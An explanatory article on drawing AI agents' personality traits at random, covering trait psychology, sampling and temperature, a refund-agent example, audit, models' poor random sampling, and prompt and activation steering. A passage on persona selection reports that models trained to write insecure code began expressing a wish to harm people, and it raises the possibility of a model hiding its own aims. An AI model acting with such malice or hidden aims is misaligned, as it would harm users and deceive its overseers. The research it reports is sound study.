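# Sampling an AI agent's personality at random: effects on predictability, verification and audit

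## What it means to draw an agent's personality from a distribution

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its text can trigger actions such as sending a message or paying out money. Developers usually set an agent's persona, the character the model plays, through written instructions such as "be warm", "be brief" or "hold firm on price". In most products every user gets the same persona. Some developers instead set part of it at random, using a program that picks a number for how warm or how firm the agent should be, with probabilities the developer has chosen. Two customers who send the same complaint may then get different treatment, one from a lenient agent and the other from a stubborn one.

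A program draws an agent's personality by randomly selecting a number, called a trait level, according to a set of probabilities called the personality distribution. It may draw once for a whole deployment, once per conversation or once per turn. Some agents switch between a few discrete states.

Drawing a personality at random adds chance to a system that already contains some. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far. In a process called token sampling, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

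A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the only possible tokens are "approved" at 75 percent and "declined" at 25 percent. A temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged, 0.5 sharpens them to 90 and 10 percent, and 2 flattens them to about 63 and 37 percent. At a temperature of zero, by convention, the software always chooses the most probable token.

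Computers usually make random choices with a pseudo-random generator rather than true chance. The generator is a procedure that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence. This is true of both the generator used to draw the personality and the one used to sample tokens.

### A human trait as a distribution

The vocabulary of traits comes from psychology, where a trait is a pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that stays fairly stable over time. The most widely used list is the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability). A questionnaire gives a person a score on each. Warmth is similar to agreeableness. Firmness is not on the list, but a developer can still use it, since a trait level is only a number or label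 attached to an instruction.

A single score doesn't show how much a person's behaviour varies, and psychologists argued for decades over whether behaviour varies too much for traits to exist. In 1968 Walter Mischel reviewed studies that compared people's behaviour across situations and found correlations no higher than about .3 to .4, which means that the most talkative guest at a party, for example, is often not the most talkative person in a seminar.

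William Fleeson (2001), in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality*, proposed treating the whole spread of a person's behaviour as the trait. His three studies followed people through two to three weeks of everyday life. Participants in such a study, as Fleeson (2004) explains in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, carry a handheld device and, several times a day, rate from 1 to 7 how well each of the five traits describes what they are doing at that moment. Each rating records a momentary state, and one person's ratings on one trait, plotted together, form what Fleeson calls a density distribution.

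The distributions were wide. The typical participant regularly showed nearly every level of every trait, and varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages varied from each other. Later work supports this. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites estimates that only 18 to 33 percent of the variance in Big Five states lies between people, and the rest within them. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Traits and Types* notes that an introvert will sometimes act more extraverted than an extravert does.

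Yet the centre of each person's distribution was stable. When Fleeson compared people's average level in one week with their average in another, the correlation was typically around .9. The amount of variation was also stable, with some people reliably more changeable than others. A person's mean and spread are therefore both fairly fixed, but their behaviour at any single moment is still hard to predict. The ratings are self-reports, which may exaggerate how much behaviour changes, and *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* notes a continuing debate over what averaged states capture.

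*Whole Trait Theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) added an explanatory part to the descriptive part of a trait. The descriptive part is the distribution of states, and the explanatory part is the social and cognitive mechanisms, such as goals and beliefs, that produce those states. Fleeson's earlier data had suggested such mechanisms, since people's extraversion varied with cues such as the time of day and the number of others present.

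Sampling an agent's personality uses the descriptive part of Fleeson's account without the explanatory part. A person becomes talkative at a party because of the party, whereas a program draws a high firmness at random, before the customer has typed a word. Fleeson's distributions also describe observed behaviour, so their counterpart in an agent is the distribution of expressed traits, meaning the levels an observer can measure in what the agent says and does. The personality distribution is an input to that behaviour, and nothing guarantees that the expressed traits will have the same mean or spread.

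### From the draw to the response

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers refund requests. At the start of each conversation, a program draws a firmness level on a scale from 0 to 10 from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. If the number falls below 2 or above 8, which happens about once in 370 draws, the program discards it and draws again. The program then writes the accepted level into the agent's instructions, where it stays until the conversation ends. About 68 percent of conversations get a firmness between 4 and 6, and about 2 percent get one above 7.

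Write T for the trait level, Y for the response and c for the context, which covers the customer's messages and everything else in front of the model. The process has two stages: draw T from the personality distribution, then draw Y by token sampling, given T and c. The probability of a particular response in a particular context is therefore an average over the draws:

P(Y | c) = Σₜ P(T = t) × P(Y | T = t, c)

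For a continuous scale such as the shop's, an integral replaces the sum. The formula assumes that the draw does not depend on the context, which is true here. Because the agent keeps one firmness level for a whole conversation, Y is best read as the entire transcript. The agent's replies within a conversation share a draw, so they tend to be firm or lenient together.

Some made-up figures illustrate the averaging. Suppose a customer claims a refund a few days late, and the shop's policy leaves the decision to the agent. The agent refuses 10 percent of the time when its firmness is below 4, 20 percent between 4 and 6, and 60 percent above 6. The three bands hold roughly 16, 68 and 16 percent of the draws, so the overall refusal rate is about 25 percent, but most customers face a 20 percent chance of refusal and about one in six faces a 60 percent chance.

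The context belongs in the formula because the same trait instruction has different effects in different settings. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) prompted agents to be high or low in one Big Five trait, then put them through four kinds of conversation with a neutral partner. One was a refund dispute with the agent as the buyer. Buyers prompted to be highly agreeable eventually conceded more than 40 percent of the refund they had first demanded, while disagreeable ones stayed under 10 percent for most of the exchange. Yet the agreeable buyers reached a deal in only 20 percent of disputes, and the disagreeable ones in none. In a cooperative task, ranking artworks to rescue from a fire, agents prompted to be agreeable reached agreement in 90 percent of cases and disagreeable ones in 70 percent. Every rate they report is a multiple of ten percent, which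 suggests few conversations per condition, so the exact gaps deserve little weight.

Han and colleagues interpret these shifts through Whole Trait Theory, as adaptation to the situation rather than inconsistency. Their data show that context changes how a trait is expressed, but they leave it to future work to test directly whether anything inside the model resembles the mechanisms the theory proposes for people.

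### Why developers want variety, and the case for a fixed personality

The most common reason to draw personalities is to simulate a population. *Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* (2025) sampled 2,500 simulated people from a "persona matrix" of social class, psychological profile and demographic background, designed to mirror the United States. The instructions for one, Agent 712, describe a white woman from a middle-income family in the urban Northeast, high in neuroticism and conscientiousness. *CollabSim* (2026), a method for studying how agents work together, draws each Big Five trait independently and combines the traits with age, gender, education and occupation in a written description. It includes the traits because demographic details alone account for only a limited part of the variation in people's behaviour.

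Drawing each trait independently ignores the correlations between traits in real populations. Developers can account for these correlations by using published statistics. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) describes earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who built profiles from the published means, standard deviations and correlations of a personality questionnaire. These synthetic profiles gave results very similar to those from profiles that real participants had filled in.

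Another use is testing other agents. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) generates simulated users from an editable list of behaviours common in real people, such as terseness. A refund agent tested only with patient, articulate customers may do badly with a curt one. Training exercises and games need varied characters for much the same reason. In *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (2026), each character has a value of −1, 0 or 1 on every Big Five trait, which the software turns into adjectives in the prompt. The researchers set those values themselves, but the values could also be drawn at random.

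*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) found that independent agents cluster on the model's default answer, to a degree that depends on the scenario. Running many copies of a model and relying on token sampling may therefore produce too little variety. The paper instead models the distribution of responses directly and then assigns those responses to characters. Drawing trait levels at random is a weaker remedy because it varies only the instructions, and the answers may not vary with them. According to *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), studies that steer models with personas typically do not check whether the models' responses preserve the intended distribution of traits.

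There is also a commercial motive for varying agents' personalities. In *Deterministic AI Agent Personality Expression through Standard Psychological Diagnostics*, Kruijssen and Emmons (2025) argue that agents all sound alike and that this will limit their appeal as their numbers grow. But they want each agent's personality to stay constant, even as it differs from the others. They gave ten agents, built to trade cryptocurrency, a written template with a score from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait. Each agent then took a 50-item personality test, and Kruijssen and Emmons compared the results with the template.

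On a combined index from 0 to 1, accuracy ranged from 0.63 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.79 for o1, both OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken. Agents using the better models scored close to their templates on extraversion, conscientiousness and neuroticism. The templates set openness at levels from 2 to 5, but the agents scored between 3 and 5, generally higher than their templates specified.

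"Deterministic" is used loosely here. Answers to single questions scattered widely around the template, and the accuracy appeared only after averaging over many questions. Kruijssen and Emmons welcome the scatter as human-like, and say that agents without it would be "too perfect and thereby too predictable". In the formula, each of their agents has a personality distribution with all its weight on one value, so token sampling is the only remaining source of randomness. The test measured accuracy on a questionnaire and did not examine how the agents trade. Agreement with a template is also different from agreement between repeated runs of the same agent.

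The ten templates were also drawn, in a sense, because GPT-4o wrote them under instructions to make the agents varied. Kruijssen and Emmons consider them a representative sample because their means and standard deviations are close to those of a uniform distribution. But two of the ten have identical scores on all five traits. With 3,125 possible profiles, ten independent, uniform draws would contain such a match only about 1.4 percent of the time. One match proves little, but a language model that invents characters is not a random number generator, and nobody can state the parameters of the distribution it used, whereas the shop in the refund example can state its parameters exactly.

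### Predictability, verification and auditability

An agent can have a random personality without being unpredictable, and it can be unpredictable without being unsafe or unaccountable. People often object that a random personality must make an agent unpredictable, and therefore unsafe and unaccountable, but this treats separate properties as one.

Predictability is how well someone can forecast what the agent will do, and it depends on what that person knows and what they are forecasting. For a late claim at the refund shop, someone who knows only the overall rate would put the chance of refusal at 25 percent. An employee who can see that the program drew a firmness of 7.1 would put it at 60 percent. For ten thousand such claims, someone who knows only the overall rate can accurately forecast about 2,500 refusals, give or take 90, provided the 25 percent is right and the conversations are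 independent. Fleeson's participants showed a similar pattern, with behavior that was erratic from moment to moment but steady on average.

Verification means showing with a stated confidence, before or during use, that the agent meets its acceptable limits. The limits are a maximum failure rate, where a failure is a response, conversation or run that breaks a stated rule, and a permitted range of expressed traits. At the shop, the obvious rule is that the agent must never deny a refund to which the policy entitles the customer. Firmness may change how hard the agent bargains over a late claim, but the agent must still follow that rule. Verifying this requires a low failure rate across a large enough sample of conversations, not a forecast of each one. A fixed personality doesn't guarantee that the agent meets the limits, since an agent with firmness pinned at 5 and temperature at zero could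 wrongly refuse every claim for a cracked screen.

Auditability is the ability of an authorised party to reconstruct and check what the agent did and how it came to do it. Suppose a customer complains that the agent bullied her in March. An investigator will want the firmness level drawn for her conversation, the instructions that contained it, the model version and the full transcript. If the shop stored these records, the investigator can examine the case even if no one ever tested the agent. Without them, a shop that had tested the agent thoroughly could tell her that about 2 percent of conversations get a firmness above 7, but not whether hers was one of them.

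## How and when the personality is drawn

The refund agent from the last section gets a new firmness level at the start of each conversation. The shop could instead run the same code once, when it installs the agent, or before every reply. The personality distribution would be the same, but customers would have quite different experiences.

### One draw per deployment, per conversation or per turn

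If the shop draws the agent's firmness once per deployment, every customer deals with the same firmness until the shop replaces the agent, and there is a 2 percent chance that it is above 7. If the shop draws once per conversation, about 2 customers in 100 get a firmness above 7 for the whole conversation. If it draws before every reply, a customer who gets ten replies has about a one in five chance of getting at least one written at a firmness above 7, but will rarely get two. Averaged over many deployments, 2 percent of replies are written at a firmness above 7 in all three cases.

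The timing also determines whether the shop can forecast its totals. The earlier forecast of about 2,500 refusals in ten thousand late claims assumed a separate draw for each conversation. With a single draw for the whole deployment, the total would be near 1,000 if the firmness drawn was below 4, near 2,000 if it was between 4 and 6, and near 6,000 if it was above 6. The shop would almost never see 2,500, and serving more customers would not bring the refusal rate closer to 25 percent, because all the customers share one draw.

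Some research systems draw the personality once, when they create the agent. *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives each new agent eight random weights, one for each of Carl Jung's psychological types, such as extraverted thinking. The agent's dominant type gets a weight between 0.30 and 1, its auxiliary type gets one between 0.06 and 0.30, and the other six get at most 0.06 each. The software then divides each weight by the total so that the weights sum to 1.

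Dividing the weights by their total changes their distribution. For example, if the draws are 0.35, 0.07 and six weights of 0.06, they total 0.78, so the division raises each of the six to 0.077, above its stated ceiling. Anyone declaring such an agent's personality distribution therefore has to describe the weights after the division. The draw sets only the starting weights. The agent temporarily adds 0.06 to the weight of whichever type suits the situation and later considers whether to make the change permanent.

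In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world where agents gather food, trade and reproduce, each agent receives its traits at the start of its life, and every prompt includes them. Its offspring inherit those traits with mutations, so a child's personality distribution depends on the traits its parent happened to have.

Redrawing the personality at every turn doesn't fully reset an agent, because its earlier replies stay in the context. A model that wrote "we make no exceptions" at a firmness of 8 still has that sentence in its context when it writes the next reply at a firmness of 4. A developer can also make each draw depend on the previous one, so that the personality tends to change gradually.

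### A personality that moves between states

*Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail an agent of this kind, which plays a difficult patient so that medical students can practise calming one down. A state machine is always in one state from a fixed list and moves between states according to rules. This agent has one machine for agency, which runs from submissive to dominant, and another for communion, which runs from cold to warm. Each has five states, so there are 25 combinations.

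Each state has a short text. The text for a fairly submissive state tells the model to leave decisions to the other person, raise complaints with restraint and phrase things cautiously. The software combines the texts for the two current states with a fixed description of the patient to form the model's instructions for the next reply.

When the user sends a message, a language model scores it for dominance and warmth. The software uses the scores to update its estimate of the user's personality, then uses that estimate to adjust the probabilities for the patient's next state. It draws a state on each axis and swaps in the matching texts, and then the model writes its reply.

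For each axis, the probability of moving to state s is a weighted sum of four parts:

P(next = s) = w_d × D(s) + w_c × C(s) + w_q × Q(s) + w_o × O(s)

D is a bell curve centred on the default state, where the patient starts, and C is a bell curve centred on the current state. Q holds state probabilities carried over from earlier turns, which make the patient's state slower to change. O is the outside influence, which comes from the user. Pielage and colleagues settled on weights of 0.5 for C, 0.1 for D and 0.1 for O, which leaves 0.3 for Q because the weights sum to 1.

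Here is one transition on the warmth axis, using those weights and otherwise invented numbers. The states run from 0 (hostile) to 4 (very warm). The patient's default is state 1, and its current state is 2. The user has just sent a friendly message that points entirely to state 3.

| Part | Weight | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default state | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
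| Current state | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Earlier probabilities | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Outside influence | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Next state** | | **0.04** | **0.25** | **0.50** | **0.21** | **0** |

The probability of state 1, for example, is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.25. The program draws the state by picking a random number between 0 and 1. A number up to 0.04 gives state 0, up to 0.29 gives state 1, up to 0.79 gives state 2, and anything higher gives state 3. If the number is 0.27, the draw gives state 1, and the patient turns colder straight after a friendly message.

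The software also updates the earlier probabilities for use at the next turn. It takes a weighted average of the default (0.2), their old values (0.6) and the outside influence (0.2). It leaves out the current state and scales up the other weights so they sum to 1. In the example, the earlier probability of state 3 rises from 0.20 to 0.32. A friendly user therefore keeps some influence on later turns even when the current draw does not produce a friendly state.

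The standard deviation of the two bell curves controls how likely the patient is to move into neighbouring states. Pielage and colleagues report 0.1 for the patient. If the unit is one state, as the numbering of the states suggests, the curves are much narrower than the ones in the table, and nearly all of each curve falls on its central state. The default then has a probability of at least 0.1 at every turn, whatever the user does, so the chance of at least one return to the default over fifteen turns is 79 percent or more.

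Pielage and colleagues saw such returns to the default state when 40 people chatted in German with a simulated patient that wanted an appointment and started out dominant and uncooperative. In some conversations of more than fifteen turns, repeated clashes over the appointment made users more forceful. The patient was designed to become more submissive in response, but it occasionally went back to its dominant default instead. The researchers attribute this to the probabilistic transitions, and the weight on the default state would have this effect.

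On average, the patient's selected state became warmer as users treated it warmly, and less dominant over time. The software selects these states, and its formula moves the patient towards warmth when the user is warm. The plots therefore show that the mechanism ran as designed, but they do not measure how warm the patient's replies were.

The software can also run in a deterministic mode, which skips the draw and always moves to the most probable state (state 2 in the table). Pielage and colleagues say this "greatly improves model stability", though they give no figures. They use it to track the user's personality, where random exploration would only add error. They did not use it for the patient. With half the weight on the current state and a very narrow bell curve, no other state could ever be more probable, so the patient's personality would never change in this mode. For the user they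 chose a standard deviation of 0.6 and an outside influence of 0.2, which allows the estimate to move.

Even if the transitions were deterministic, token sampling would still vary the wording of each reply. The scores are also unreliable. Pielage and colleagues compared several models' ratings of 109 messages with those of three psychology experts, using an eleven-point scale. GPT-4.1 mini, which they chose for the user study, matched the experts' median rating for dominance on about 10 percent of messages at best and came within one point on a third. It did better on warmth, coming within one point on 52 or 73 percent of messages, depending on the prompt. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, and sorting the scores into five states may hide some of the errors.

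The formula in the last section assumes that the draw does not depend on the context, and the patient also breaks this assumption. The user's messages help set the probabilities, so P(T = t) becomes P(T = t | c). The developer can still publish every weight, but nobody can say how often the patient will be hostile without knowing how its users will behave. Given an assumption about the users, one can calculate that frequency using Markov chains.

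### Asking the model to make the draw

Pielage and colleagues use ordinary code to make the random choice. Two studies from 2026 show that the model would not follow the distribution if a developer instead told it to pick a firmness from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models for one random value at a time, in 1,024 separate calls, and compared the results with the requested distribution. They asked for a whole number from 0 to 9, a decimal between 0 and 1, and a value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The models often described the distribution correctly but failed to sample from it. Certain numbers, such as 7 and 42, came up far too often. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3 answered 42 every time it was asked to choose a number from 1 to 100.

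The order of the options also affects which one the models choose. When the researchers asked for a random choice from left, right, up, down and fire, the models chose "up" most often. When the researchers moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, the models favoured "left" and "right".

These failures can occur even though token sampling is random. To draw firmness correctly, the model would have to give the tokens for 4, 5 and 6 the probabilities that the normal distribution assigns to them, and nothing ensures that it does. If the model reasons in writing first, it may settle on a number before it reaches the answer, and the token probabilities are then no longer those of a fresh draw.

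Gu and colleagues asked for a digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning, and examined the token probabilities. The reasoning version of OLMo 3, an open model, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69 percent. The base version, which had only learned to predict text, gave every digit between 6 and 14 percent. The researchers suggest that post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes the bias much worse. Raising the temperature brought the results closer to the target, but they still failed the statistical tests at every setting up to 10, and many answers were unusable at the highest settings.

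Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 distributions. They collected 1,000 values for each distribution both in one response and in 1,000 separate calls. When a model wrote all the values in one response, the median model passed the statistical test for one of the 15 distributions, and the best model passed for six. With separate calls, 10 of the 11 models passed for none, and the other passed for only one, a weighted coin flip.

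In one long response, the model can see its earlier values and compensate for them. An agent that draws its personality once per conversation can't see its earlier draws, so the separate calls, which gave worse results, are the relevant test.

With a thousand samples, a statistical test can detect even a trivial bias, so a model can fail it with only a small error. Zhao and colleagues also measured how far the values would have to move, on average, to match the target distribution. For a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, that distance was at least 0.15 for every model when each value was drawn in a separate call. A model that answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25, so the errors are substantial.

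In the experiment closest to drawing a personality, Zhao and colleagues asked six models to describe a person in a coat, 1,000 times each. The heights were supposed to follow a normal distribution with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The average heights were close, at 171 to 173 cm, but the standard deviations were only 0.9 to 5.6 cm, so the descriptions included far too few tall and short people. Coat colours were supposed to be spread evenly over seven options, but one model made 96 percent of the coats green.

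If the spread of firmness shrank in the same way, the shop's average would look right but most of the variety would be gone. With a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1, the same ratio GPT-4o produced for height, almost no customer would get a firmness above 7. Some shops might welcome the narrower range, but it is not the distribution they declared, and a different model or a reworded prompt could distort it in another direction.

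Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, tried to fix the problem in the simplest case, a weighted coin. They asked each of four models for a 0 or a 1, 100 times at each of 101 probabilities of a 1. For Llama 3.1 70B, the observed frequency of 1s differed from the requested probability by about 20 percentage points on average. When the prompt gave the probabilities of both outcomes instead of only the probability of a 1, the average error fell from 25 points to 12. No single wording worked best for every model, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

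Their remedy adapts rejection sampling, a standard method in which a program draws values from a distribution that is easy to sample and discards some so that the rest follow a target distribution. Suppose the target is 70 percent ones and 30 percent zeros, and a fair coin generates the proposals. The program keeps every 1 and keeps each 0 with probability 3/7. Out of 100 proposals, it keeps about 50 ones and 21 zeros, so about 70 percent of the kept values are ones. In verbalized rejection sampling, ordinary code flips the coin, and the language model reads a description of both distributions and decides whether to keep the result.

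This cut Llama's average error from about 20 points to 6. Even a perfect coin would miss by about 3 points, because 100 flips rarely match the true probability exactly. The improvement is surprising because the model still has to decide at random whether to keep a value. But one of the two outcomes (1, in the example) requires no random decision, and the models handled that case well, so their bias affects only the other outcome. Xiao and colleagues found that the prompt accounted for part of the gain and the procedure for much of the rest. The models often calculated the acceptance probability incorrectly, yet telling Llama how to calculate it correctly made the full method slightly worse.

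The method does not help a developer who wants to draw a personality, because the program it needs to flip the coin could draw the firmness directly. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that one could bypass the model, but they are mainly interested in what models can do through language alone.

Models are much better at converting a random number than at producing one. When Gu and colleagues gave models a random decimal between 0 and 1 and asked for the matching value from a normal distribution, the Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters passed the test. The calculation involves no chance, so 0.98 always yields a firmness of about 7.05 under the shop's distribution. Ordinary code does this calculation exactly and with very little compute, so there is little reason to leave it to the model.

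Letting the model write and run its own code works only if the random seed changes between calls. Gu and colleagues found that the models' programs usually set no seed, and that the environment running them appeared to start from the same one each time, so separate calls returned the same "random" numbers. Telling the model to seed the generator from the current time helped, but Gemini 2.5 did not always do so, and calls made at nearly the same moment could still be biased. A developer can make the same mistake. If the refund program restarts with a fixed seed for each conversation, every customer gets the same firmness.

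Outside code should therefore draw the trait level, using a generator that keeps its state between conversations, and pass the result to the model. Gu and colleagues propose something similar, a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls. Their tests and those of Zhao and colleagues do not cover the newest models, and a future model might learn to sample well. Outside code would still have the advantage of an explicit distribution and draws that are easy to record.

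### When nobody specifies a distribution

Most agents have no trait level and no code to draw one. They may still behave like different characters on different occasions, and one account of how language models work may explain why.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a language model learns to imitate a huge range of characters while learning to predict text. Predicting the next line of a story or forum argument requires some model of the person speaking. Post-training then refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it. The three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and say the idea predates them.

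On this account, training examples act as evidence about what the Assistant is like. Earlier researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, and found that the models also began expressing a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues argue that slipping security holes into someone's code is evidence of malice, so the training makes malicious characters more probable. When the user's prompt in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the code is no longer a sign of malice, and the broader bad behaviour does not appear. Studies of models' internals also fit this account. For instance, activating an internal representation of sarcasm makes the Assistant sarcastic.

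Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The model might have aims of its own that the character hides, or it might be more like a neutral simulator with no aims beyond the character's. They mainly describe how training shapes a character, and they do not claim that the model picks a new one at random for each conversation.

Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R2A*, build on this idea to describe what happens in a single task. They start from an inconsistency. They gave a model a fixed description of an "accountable professional", who asks for missing information, admits when a task is impossible, questions false premises and changes position only when the evidence warrants it. The same description improved performance on some tasks, barely affected others and made several worse. They explain this by dividing the model's behaviour into two stages:

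π(τ | x, p) = ∫ q(z | x, p) P(τ | x, z) dz

Here x is the task and its context, p is the written persona description, z is the version of the persona that the model adopts for this task, and τ is everything the model then produces. Persona selection, q, is the probability of adopting each version. Persona realization, P, is the probability of each output given the adopted version. An agent can go wrong by adopting an unsuitable version, such as a professional who asks questions when the task is already clear, or by adopting a suitable one and carrying it out badly.

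The equation has the same form as the one for the refund agent, with z in place of the trait level, but nobody has specified q, which has no stated mean or standard deviation and changes with the context. Zhang and colleagues describe the two stages as a way of analysing behaviour, without claiming that the model contains separate parts for them. Because z cannot be observed, they train a model to choose it better by rewarding a visible substitute, such as whether the model asked a question or answered straight away.

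The outputs alone may not show how much of the variation comes from the agent adopting different characters. Suppose an agent with no drawn trait refuses a quarter of late claims. It might adopt a strict character that always refuses in a quarter of conversations, or it might always adopt the same character, which refuses a quarter of the time. A single decision from each conversation cannot distinguish the two. Several decisions in one conversation could help, since a strict character would tend to refuse repeatedly, but so would a model that stays consistent with its earlier replies.

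Drawing firmness in outside code does not remove this hidden stage. The drawn level t goes into the instructions, and the model may still adopt different versions of a character with that firmness. Combining the two equations gives

P(Y | c) = Σₜ P(T = t) ∫ q(z | c, t) P(Y | c, z) dz

The shop controls only P(T = t), the probability of each firmness score, so two customers who both get a firmness of 6 may still have different experiences. One may meet a patient clerk who explains the policy, and the other a brusque clerk who only quotes it.

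## How a drawn trait level becomes behaviour

When the refund program draws a firmness of 6, it has only produced a number. The model still has to turn that number into words and decisions, and nothing guarantees that an agent at 6 will be firmer than one at 5. The shop can find out by fixing the level, running many conversations, scoring the firmness of each and averaging the scores. Repeating this at other levels gives a response curve, which depends on the level t and the context c:

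g(t, c) = E[X | T = t, c]

Here X is the expressed trait, and E means the average over everything that still varies once the level is fixed, including token sampling. X can also stand for an action, such as whether the agent refuses a claim. Ideally the curve would be a straight line, with each drawn level producing an equal expressed level. Measured curves often flatten, jump or reverse direction. Their shape depends partly on whether the developer describes the level in a prompt, changes the model's internal activations or blends two opposed prompts.

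### Describing the level in a prompt

The simplest method is to state the level in the agent's instructions. Some developers use only "high" and "low". *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) uses a number, such as 100 out of 100. *SAC* (2025) uses five levels of intensity, because earlier prompts treated traits as either on or off.

In *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, Kao and Volkova told six small models, all now dated, that they had high or low levels of one Big Five trait, then gave them a 50-item questionnaire 100 times per condition. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would score 5 for a high trait and 1 for a low one. GPT-4o Mini came close on extraversion, with 4.93 and 1.15. Claude 3 Haiku scored 4.77 for high agreeableness but 3.39 for low, so changing the instruction moved its score by only about a third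 of the scale.

Most of the misses were at the low end, and average scores hid some of them. Gemma 2 scored a convincing 1.33 for low agreeableness, yet in 100 runs it never gave a disagreeable answer to the item "Insult people". These questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how an agent will act.

In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) studied intermediate trait levels. They gave four models a score from 1 to 5 on one trait and asked for short answers to questions about preferences and outlook. They then used a classifier built on GPT-4o to estimate the trait level from the text. When a model failed to convey a middle level, the text nearly always came across as high or low. If a model tended towards one end of a trait, its middle-level texts often did too.

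Neuroticism was the hardest trait to produce. Nearly half the texts contained no detectable sign of it, and most models came across as calm even when prompted for a high score. Part of this failure may be measurement error, since the classifier's neuroticism ratings differed from human annotators' by an average of 1.77 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Molchanova and colleagues suggest that the models' default role as helpful assistants favours high agreeableness and low neuroticism.

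They also generated texts from complete five-trait profiles, drawing each trait from a normal distribution with a mean and variance taken from a dataset of 1,015,342 questionnaire answers. This is close to what the refund shop does, but the paper leaves the analysis of those texts to future work, so the results above all come from the single-trait texts.

Those results still matter for anyone who draws trait levels from a normal distribution centred on the middle of the scale, because most draws will fall at the levels that the prompts conveyed worst. If the model tends towards high agreeableness, many customers who should get a moderately agreeable agent will get a very agreeable one. Molchanova and colleagues conclude that, for most models, a choice between high and low is more reasonable than a finer scale.

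### Steering the model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. To find the direction that corresponds to a trait such as warmth, researchers often record the activations during warm replies and during cold ones, average each set, and subtract the cold average from the warm one. The result is a list of numbers called a steering vector, or a persona vector when it represents a character trait. The software then adds a multiple of it while the model writes:

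h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the vector and α is the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait and a negative one pushes it away. A program that draws personalities could draw α directly or convert a drawn trait level into a value of α. Either way, the developer needs access to the model's internals, which companies do not usually give when they sell models through an online interface.

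The same value of α has different effects in different systems. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found that Llama 3.3 70B produced gibberish once α passed 0.4 in either direction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models away from flattering agreement with the user. The best setting for a Gemma model was 2,000, while a Qwen model was more sensitive to α and sometimes degraded at 500.

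Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured how 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B changed as steering strength rose from 1 to 20. The behaviours included personality traits, deception, talking like a pirate and imitating Marie Curie. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. Trait expression typically followed an inverted U, peaking at low to moderate strengths. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at the highest strengths. A likely reason for the decline in the trait is that strong steering moves the activations outside their normal range, which makes the text too incoherent to express much of it.

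Steered responses were much less coherent and relevant than prompted ones. Coherence averaged 49.3 against about 88, and relevance averaged 44.0 against about 80. Steering produced slightly higher trait scores than prompting the same model on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9), but far lower scores on public figures (51.4 against 89.1), perhaps because a vector can change a model's manner without supplying facts such as the details of Marie Curie's life.

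Bas and Novak are less consistent about which behaviours respond best. They describe the curves for personality traits as peaking lower than those for characters such as pirates, but they report much higher averages for personality traits. They also warn that the judge may score caricature too highly. The general shape of the curve is therefore better supported than the ranking.

Other studies found different relationships between steering strength and behaviour. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), the probability of the target behaviour followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at either end and rising steeply in the middle. At very large strengths this pattern broke down and the probability drifted towards 50 percent, so an agent with an extreme setting would show the target behaviour only about half the time.

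Steering can also add little to a trait that the model already shows strongly. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) calls a trait "natural" if the model scores at least 70 out of 100 on it without steering and gains no more than 10 points from strong steering. Drawing different positive steering strengths for such a trait would produce little variety in behaviour.

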